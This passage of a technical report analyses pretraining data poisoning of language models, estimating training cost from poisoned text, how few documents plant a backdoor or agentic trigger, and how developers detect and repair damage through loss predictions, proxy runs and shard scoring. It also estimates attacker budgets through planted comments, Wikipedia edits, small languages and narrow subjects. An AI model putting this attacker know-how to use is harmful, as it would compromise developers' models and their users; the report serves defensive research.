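| 0.01% | 0.01% | 4 minutes |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 24 seconds |

The developer also needs enough spare clean text, or has to repeat some of what it has.

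The scaling law of Subramanyam and colleagues gives almost the same answer, about 11% more data when 10% of the documents are damaged, although only half the tokens in those documents were random. In the most harmful case Chudnovsky and colleagues found, repeated text made up a tenth of the tokens and wasted a third of the computation, so the developer would need about 50% more computation, four to five times the increase from dilution alone. At a poison rate of 0.01%, five times the increase from dilution would add 20 minutes of training.

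The estimate is more pessimistic if damage falls only with the square root of the poison rate. If 10% poison raised the loss by 0.01 nats, 0.01% would then raise it by about 0.0003 nats. Making up for that would take about 0.4% more computation, or three hours, on the illustrative loss curve used earlier to explain compute efficiency. Nobody has measured damage at such low rates, so this is only a guess at how bad it could be.

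Finding the poison early reduces the training time lost. If 10% of the tokens are useless and the developer finds and removes the remaining ones a quarter of the way through the run, the model has missed 2.5% of its planned clean text, which 17 hours of extra training would replace. A developer who finds the poison before training loses only the time needed to filter it out.

Restarting would take much longer. Graf and colleagues note that fixing a poisoned pretraining corpus may mean retraining the model from scratch, which in this example would take up to four weeks. If the poison had only diluted the training data, continuing would be faster at any of these rates. A developer might still restart after finding text that could have planted a backdoor, because they wouldn't know what the poison had done. The time lost would then not depend on the poison rate.

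### Where less text is enough

Training on a smaller corpus doesn't by itself raise the poison rate. If a developer trains a small model on a random 1% of a large corpus, the sample contains about 1% of the poison and 1% of the clean text. The damage may be somewhat larger, because a model with less data gains more from each extra token. But the extra computation is the same percentage of a much shorter run. Graf and colleagues' largest model took about nine hours to train, so 11% more would have added about an hour.

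The poisoned share rises when a developer uses all of one source and little else. The language-modelling dataset WikiText consists entirely of Wikipedia text, so poisoning 6.5% of the articles could affect up to 6.5% of the data. Repeating a source also raises the share. If the developer of the 15-trillion-token corpus used Wikipedia ten times, replacing 6.5% of its articles would give a poison rate of about 0.01% instead of 0.001%. An attacker's comments can also make up a larger share if they are on pages that the developer repeats. In the Olmo 3 mix, such pages appear up to seven times.

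An attacker needs less text to poison the same share of a small language's data. Suppose that only 1 billion tokens of text in some language remain after curation. An attacker would need 10 million tokens, or about 7,000 average-length pages, to make up 1% of that text. At the average rates used above, roughly 1,200 domains could supply them in one crawl, compared with 18 million domains for 1% of the whole corpus. The poison would be less than 0.0001% of all the training data, so it would hardly affect the model in any other language.

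Planting comments would help this attacker less than publishing their own pages. About 1.5% of pages accept comments, and one planted comment on each would make up under 4% of the words on those pages, or only about 0.05% of all the text. The share would be no higher in a small language unless pages that accept comments are more common in that language than in the crawl as a whole.

Wikipedia could matter far more in languages where it makes up much of the training text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 8.2% of articles in the median language's Wikipedia and 25.3% in the most exposed one. If Wikipedia made up half of a language's text, replacing those shares of articles would poison about 4% and 13% of the text, respectively. Editing limits and bans make such rates unlikely in practice. Graf and colleagues also argue that poison could saturate low-resource languages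 more easily, but they didn't measure this.

An attacker needs the least text when targeting a narrow subject. Graf and colleagues shifted their largest untuned model's preference between rival firms with 520,000 poisoned tokens, equal to roughly 10,000 surviving comments. Poisoning 0.1% of the whole corpus would take 300 million comments.

### How much a trigger needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that 250 documents totaling about 420,000 tokens could plant a backdoor in every model it tested. Poisoning 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus would take about 360,000 times as much text, and poisoning 0.1% would take about 36,000 times.

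In a newer study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found effects from a similar amount of text. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, including poison that taught the models to produce an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents, programs that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. At a poison rate of 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, the largest model produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. When the trigger was a rare string, it did so on 10.5%. Some effect remained at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens.

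In the same models, fluent poisoned text making up 0.1% of the pretraining data had little measured effect on general quality. Their average benchmark score after pretraining stayed within one point of the clean model's at every size, and the largest poisoned model scored 58.5% against 58.3% for the clean one. Scores on one of the five benchmarks were close to chance, so a small loss of quality could have gone unnoticed.

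Nobody knows whether 500,000 tokens would still be enough in a corpus 150 times as large, with 15 trillion tokens. But even if an attacker needed the same share of the corpus, 0.0005%, that would be 75 million tokens, about half of what they could place by leaving one comment on every open page in a crawl.

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try to comment on between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus. They count each short comment as one document, though the documents in the 250-document study were about 34 times as long. Matching the number of tokens would take about 8,400 surviving comments and 6.5 million pages, which is only 0.3% of one crawl.

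## Detecting damage with held-out loss and small trial runs

A backdoor planted with a few hundred thousand tokens hardly changes a model's average performance, so developers have to look for it in other ways. Damage to general quality should show up in the measurements they already make. They can compare the model's loss on clean held-out data with the loss they expected, or train small models that differ only in whether their data includes a suspect source. They can also have a trusted model score each shard (one of the files that make up a large corpus).

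### Comparing held-out loss with a prediction

Developers usually train a large model once, so they have no clean twin to compare it with. They can use a prediction instead. They train smaller models on data they trust, fit a scaling law to the losses, and calculate what the large model should reach after D tokens. At each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, they look at the gap

r(D) = L_measured(D) − L_predicted(D).

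If the gap stays positive or grows, something is wrong, but a bad training setting or a software fault could cause it as easily as poisoned data.

The prediction would have to be extremely accurate, because under the 2022 scaling law, 1% useless text raises the loss by only 0.00024 nats at 15 trillion tokens. Subramanyam and colleagues fitted their law for next-token prediction to the same runs in two standard ways, by least squares and by a method that gives outliers less weight. For clean data at 10 billion tokens, their largest training size, the two curves differ by 0.002 nats. An error that large at 15 trillion tokens would hide about 8% useless text. A developer with many larger runs can probably predict the loss more accurately, but would need an error about one-eighth as large to notice 1% useless text.

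The held-out text also has to stay the same. Subramanyam and colleagues estimated a loss floor of 3.44 nats on text from the training source and 4.55 on text from elsewhere, so changing the test set could move the loss far more than any plausible poison would.

Training loss is more sensitive to gibberish than held-out loss is. On random tokens, a model with GPT-2's vocabulary can hardly do better than guessing uniformly, which gives a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats. If its loss on normal text is 3 nats, 1% random tokens add about 0.08 nats to the average training loss, over 300 times the rise in clean held-out loss at 15 trillion tokens. Ru and colleagues found that the loss on random noise in the training set fell very slowly, so the excess also lasts. But a new language or a larger share of code also changes the training loss, so a developer would have to track it separately for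 each source.

### How developers use proxy runs

In a proxy comparison, the developer trains two small models that differ only in their data and compares their loss on clean held-out data, instead of comparing one model's loss with a prediction.

Developers already use small trial runs to choose data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) reports that data teams at leading AI companies routinely train small models on candidate datasets and recommend the best one to a separate team, which then tunes the large model's training settings. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also describes this approach as standard, and says developers rank each corpus by the small model's benchmark accuracy or loss.

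Choosing the proportions of a mix takes more runs. In the RegMix method, the developer draws many random mixtures of the available sources, trains a tiny model on each, and fits a regression that predicts the loss from the proportions. *GEM* (2026) uses models of 1 million parameters and 256 mixtures, fitting the regression to 205 of the mixtures and testing it on the other 51. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) uses 512 mixtures at the same model size.

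To test a suspect source, a developer would train one group of models on the normal mix and another on the mix without that source. The second mix would include more of the remaining text, so that both groups train on the same number of tokens. Six of the 23 datasets that Wang and colleagues compared were built this way, each leaving one source out of the Pile.

The comparison measures how useful a source is relative to the text that replaces it, so it can't distinguish poison from ordinary useless text. It can also miss poison in a good source, because a collection of blogs with a few planted comments may still be more useful than its replacement.

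### How well small runs predict large ones

Researchers usually measure the agreement between small and large models with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of datasets and dᵢ is the difference between the ranks that the two models give to dataset i. A value of 1 means that both put the datasets in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. If a small model swaps the best two of four datasets, ρ is 0.8.

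| Source | Small models | Large model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmix* (2026) | 1 million parameters | 1 billion parameters | 0.73 |
| *Olmix* | 15 million or more | 1 billion parameters | Above 0.89 |
| Wang and colleagues, usual learning rate | 70–125 million | GPT-2 Large | Below 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues, much lower learning rate | 70–125 million | GPT-2 Large | Above 0.92 |

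Wang and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models and tuned the large models' training settings separately for each dataset, as a real training team would. With the usual learning rate, which sets how far each update moves a model's parameters, the small models often misjudged the datasets. When the researchers picked only the few datasets that the small models ranked highest, the large model's loss could be more than 0.25 nats higher than with the best dataset.

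In one example, researchers compared the DCLM corpus with a version that had more repetition removed. At one common learning rate, a 125-million-parameter model had a lower loss and better benchmark scores when trained on the original. At a slightly higher rate, it did better on both measures when trained on the version with less repetition.

They explain the reversal with a single training step. If the model takes a step with learning rate η on some text, its validation loss changes by approximately

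ΔL_val ≈ −η × (g_val · g) + ½η² × gᵀHg,

where g is the gradient on the training text, g_val is the gradient on the validation text, and H is the curvature of the validation loss. The first term depends on how well the two gradients line up, and the second on curvature. Because the second term contains η², it fades at low learning rates, and only the alignment remains. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual.

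That advice may work better for choosing datasets than for finding poison. Alignment measures how similar the training text is to the validation text, so at a very low learning rate an unusual but useful source can look much like a bad one. Harm that comes through the curvature term would also mostly disappear at that rate. None of the 23 datasets contained deliberate poison, so the experiments don't show whether these problems matter.

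The choice of validation text also matters. *Domain2Vec* (2025) describes a test that used models of 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters to rank six mixtures of web and knowledge-focused text on 20 validation sets. The ranking on a given validation set hardly changed with model size, but it varied greatly between validation sets. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* states that loss on generic text correlates poorly with later benchmark performance.

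The datasets in these studies also differ from each other far more than a lightly poisoned corpus differs from its clean version. A high correlation across 23 varied datasets is weak evidence that a small model can rank two corpora that differ in 1% of their text. The large models had at most 1.6 billion parameters, so the results are also weak evidence about the biggest commercial models.

### How many runs a comparison takes

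Two runs on identical data end with slightly different losses because their random seeds differ. To tell a real effect from this variation, a developer needs about

n = 2σ²(z_α + z_β)² / δ²

runs in each arm. Here σ is the standard deviation of the loss between seeds, and δ is the smallest difference the developer wants to detect. The value z_α is 1.645 if the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and z_β is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

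Guo and colleagues trained three clean 160-million-parameter models, and their final losses had a standard deviation of 0.001 nats. By the 2022 scaling law, 1% useless text costs 0.0022 nats in a run of 5 billion tokens, so

n = 2 × 0.001² × 6.18 / 0.0022² ≈ 2.6,

or three runs per arm. The table applies the formula to other shares of useless text. It keeps σ at 0.001 throughout, although nobody has measured σ for a run of 15 trillion tokens.

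| Useless text | Rise in loss at 5 billion tokens | Runs per arm | Rise in loss at 15 trillion tokens | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.024 | 1 | 0.0025 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.0022 | 3 | 0.00024 | About 220 |
| 0.1% | 0.00022 | About 250 | 0.000024 | About 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.000022 | About 25,000 | 0.0000024 | About 2.2 million |

Guo and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on 0.66 billion tokens in about an hour on one Nvidia H200 processor. At that speed, a run of 5 billion tokens takes under eight hours, and three runs in each of two arms take about 46 processor-hours. The developer has enough compute to repeat this comparison many times.

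Detecting poisoned text that makes up 0.01% of the training data would take about 380,000 processor-hours. That would make no sense if the text only dilutes the data, because it would waste about four minutes of a four-week run, or roughly 400 processor-hours on a cluster of 6,144 processors like Reflection's.

The estimate of three runs is optimistic because the standard deviation behind it, 0.001 nats, was measured from three runs. The true value could plausibly be between 0.0005 and 0.006, and at 0.002 the developer would need 10 runs per arm. Bad text may also make the results vary more. In the same experiments, the standard deviation was 0.003 nats with 10% random sequences and 0.017 with 50%.

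The expected difference is uncertain too. With the constants that Subramanyam and colleagues fitted, damage to 1% of the documents would raise the loss by only about 0.0008 nats at 5 billion tokens. The developer would then need about 19 runs per arm, which is still affordable for one suspect source.

Testing many sources produces false alarms. If a developer tests 100 harmless sources with a 5% chance of a false alarm each, about five will look harmful. Cutting the chance to 0.05% per source would lower the expected number to 0.05, but would require about seven runs per arm instead of three.

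Detecting damage with benchmarks would take more runs than detecting it with loss. In the 160-million-parameter models of Guo and colleagues, 10% random sequences raised the loss by 0.032 nats, at least 10 times the variation between seeds. The same noise lowered accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 60.5% to 59.9%, while clean models differed by 0.7 points between seeds. By the formula, detecting that drop would take about 17 runs per arm.

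A developer can make a weak effect easier to detect by giving the suspect source a larger share of the small model's training data. If the source supplies 0.1% of the corpus and is entirely useless, raising its share to 10% for the small model increases the damage about a hundredfold, so the developer needs one run per arm instead of 250. The developer would also have to raise the share of an ordinary source of similar size in the same way, since too much of any narrow source can make a model worse. This test wouldn't show how much damage the source does at 0.1%, because nobody knows how the damage from harmful text shrinks at such low rates.

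### Why small runs can exaggerate or understate harm

Diluting the training data with useless text does more damage in small runs. In the table above, 1% useless text does about nine times as much damage at 5 billion tokens as at 15 trillion. Guo and colleagues measured this trend directly. When they doubled the length of training, the increase in loss from 10% random sequences fell from 0.032 to 0.023 nats. A small run is therefore a sensitive test for this kind of poison, and the developer can expect less damage in the large model.

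The damage from poison that misleads a model could instead grow with model size. Halder and colleagues found that larger models were more sensitive to poison at the rates they tested, though it isn't clear that this holds at low rates. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% poison raises a small model's held-out loss by 0.0022 nats through dilution and 0.0005 by misleading it, and that the second part is ten times larger in the large model. The small run would show an increase of 0.0027 nats. A developer who attributed all of it to dilution would expect an increase of about 0.0003 in the large model, but the actual increase would be about 0.005.

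Training models of several sizes would help separate the two cases. Damage from dilution should shrink steadily as runs get longer, so a source whose damage stays level or grows deserves a closer look. The extra runs take much more computation. Guo and colleagues needed 22 hours to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 1.6 billion tokens, so six runs of 5 billion tokens at that size would take about 400 processor-hours. The trend could also change beyond the largest size tested.

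### Scoring shards with a trusted model

A developer can also examine the text without training a model on it. As in perplexity filtering, the developer uses a trusted, already trained model to compute each document's average next-token loss. Averaging these losses over a shard, a website or a month's crawl shows where unusual text is concentrated.

Guo and colleagues scored their FineWeb sample with OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They chose it partly because it came from a different model family than the ones they were training and had been trained on a broad mix of public data. Scoring 660 million tokens took about four hours on one processor. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens would take about 91,000 processor-hours, or 15 hours on a cluster the size of Reflection's. Scoring a random 1% of each shard there would take about nine minutes.

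Average loss per shard reveals poison only if the poison is concentrated in some shards. If a developer shuffles the corpus before splitting it, every shard contains nearly the same share of poison. Averaging by website or crawl date is more informative. If one site in a thousand serves only random tokens, its average loss will be around 10 nats while ordinary sites average about 3, even though the corpus average barely changes.

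Like a perplexity filter, this method can penalise good pages on unusual subjects and favour fluent filler, so a developer should check sites with unusually low loss as well as unusually high loss.

The developer could also use the trusted model to compare gradients. In the one-step formula above, training on text whose gradient points against the clean validation gradient raises the validation loss. Wang and colleagues note that researchers widely use gradient alignment to select data. Comparing gradients takes more computation than measuring how predictable the text is, because the model has to calculate a gradient for every batch. But it estimates the effect of the text on training, which is closer to what the developer wants to know.

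The scorer may itself have been trained on the poisoned text, since most language models are trained on the same web. An older model is less likely to have been trained on a recent campaign's text, but it will also assign high loss to text about new events and products, and to new slang.

### What the checks miss

All of these checks need trusted text, and the developer may not have a clean corpus. Comparing runs with and without a source shows only how that source differs from the rest. If poison is spread evenly through every source, both runs contain the same share of it and the comparison won't reveal it. The scaling-law prediction has the same weakness when the smaller runs used the same poisoned text.

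Text from before a poisoning campaign began is a natural reference, but the web also changes without an attack, including in its subjects, site designs and amount of machine-written text. A proxy trained on this month's crawl may therefore do worse than one trained on last year's even if neither was poisoned. Comparing several consecutive months would show how much the loss normally varies, but a campaign that grew slowly would look like part of the trend.

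Poison in the held-out set can even reverse the result. If a share ε of the test text is poison, the measured loss is

L_test = (1 − ε) × L_clean + ε × L_poison.

Suppose 1% of the test set is repetitive spam. A model trained on clean data has a loss of 4 nats on that spam, and a model whose training data included similar spam has a loss of 1 nat. Even if the spam raised the second model's loss on the clean test data by 0.0022 nats, its loss on the whole test set would be 0.028 nats lower than the first model's, and the developer would conclude that the spam had helped.

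A small, hand-checked test set avoids this but covers fewer subjects. Because rankings depend strongly on the validation set, a developer would do better to use separate sets for news, code, science and each important language than to rely on a single average.

Checks based on average loss mostly miss false facts. In the earlier example, 1.2 million facts with wrong answers raised the loss by about three millionths of a nat. By the formula, a developer would need over a million runs per arm to detect that increase. Testing the model with factual questions would reveal the damage much sooner, but only if the questions covered the subjects the attacker chose. Loss and accuracy also diverged in some of the noise experiments by Ru and colleagues, so neither measure can replace the other.

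### Finding the source and repairing the model

A developer who has found damage can look for the text responsible by splitting the corpus in half by source, training a proxy model on each half, and repeating the process on the half that does worse. Suppose useless text makes up 1% of a corpus, all of it in one of 64 equal groups of sources. The bad half then contains 2% useless text and the bad quarter 4%, so the effect gets easier to see with each split. Six rounds would identify the group. Real sources differ in quality, though, and one half may do worse only because it contains fewer good articles.

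Developers who have run RegMix experiments can test many sources at once. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* found that a model that simply adds up a contribution from each source,

L ≈ Σ cᵢwᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of source i and cᵢ its fitted coefficient, already recovers most of the ordering of mixtures at larger sizes. A source with an unusually high coefficient is a suspect. If most coefficients are 3.6 and one is 4.1, moving 1% of the mix from that source to the others lowers the loss by 0.005 nats. But the method works best with a few broad categories, and a single bad website inside one of 24 topics would barely change that topic's coefficient.

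Poisoned data is easier to remove if the developer has recorded the address and crawl date of every page, because they can then delete a whole website or everything collected after a certain day. Planted comments are harder to remove because they are scattered over many respectable sites, and deleting those sites would discard the articles as well. The developer would have to extract the pages again without their comments.

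If the developer finds the poison during training, the model may need repair. The developer can remove the bad text and continue, or go back to a checkpoint from before the model trained on it. Going back helps only if the text entered at a known point, such as when the developer added a new source halfway through the run. If the corpus was shuffled from the start, every useful checkpoint comes after the model has trained on some of the poison.

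Going back to a checkpoint also discards the training on good text. By the earlier estimate, a developer can make up for a week of training with 10% useless tokens in about 17 hours, whereas going back to a checkpoint from before that week loses all seven days. In general, if the poison rate since the checkpoint is ε, going back saves time only if each poisoned token takes more than 1/ε clean tokens to offset. This threshold is 10 clean tokens at a poison rate of 10%, and 1,000 at 0.1%. The calculation assumes that clean text can undo the damage, and it doesn't apply if the developer fears a backdoor.

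The evidence that models recover is indirect. The experiments by the Guo, Ru, Subramanyam and Halder groups kept the bad text in the training data until training ended, so they don't show how quickly a model improves after a developer removes it. Ru and colleagues' larger model closed most of its gap while the noise was still in the mix. The poisoned Pythia model that trained on clean data for its last 995 steps scored about the same as the original, but the researchers didn't test it right after the poisoning, so it may never have lost much.

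Other results suggest that repair can be slow or incomplete. Clean training weakened Pythia's backdoors only gradually, and the models trained further on junk social media posts didn't fully recover after later tuning.

Halder and colleagues' theory may explain this. In their approximation, a model that starts from a poisoned checkpoint has an offset, the distance the poison moved its parameters. Further training removes the offset in each direction at the rate it learns that direction, so the offset lasts longest in the flat directions. Summed over all directions, the offset shrinks as a power of the training time rather than exponentially.

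If the theory is right, clean training would quickly repair the common patterns that dominate the average loss but take much longer to repair the rare ones. A developer who stopped as soon as the held-out loss returned to its predicted value could therefore leave the model worse at rare words and obscure subjects than if it had never been trained on the poison.
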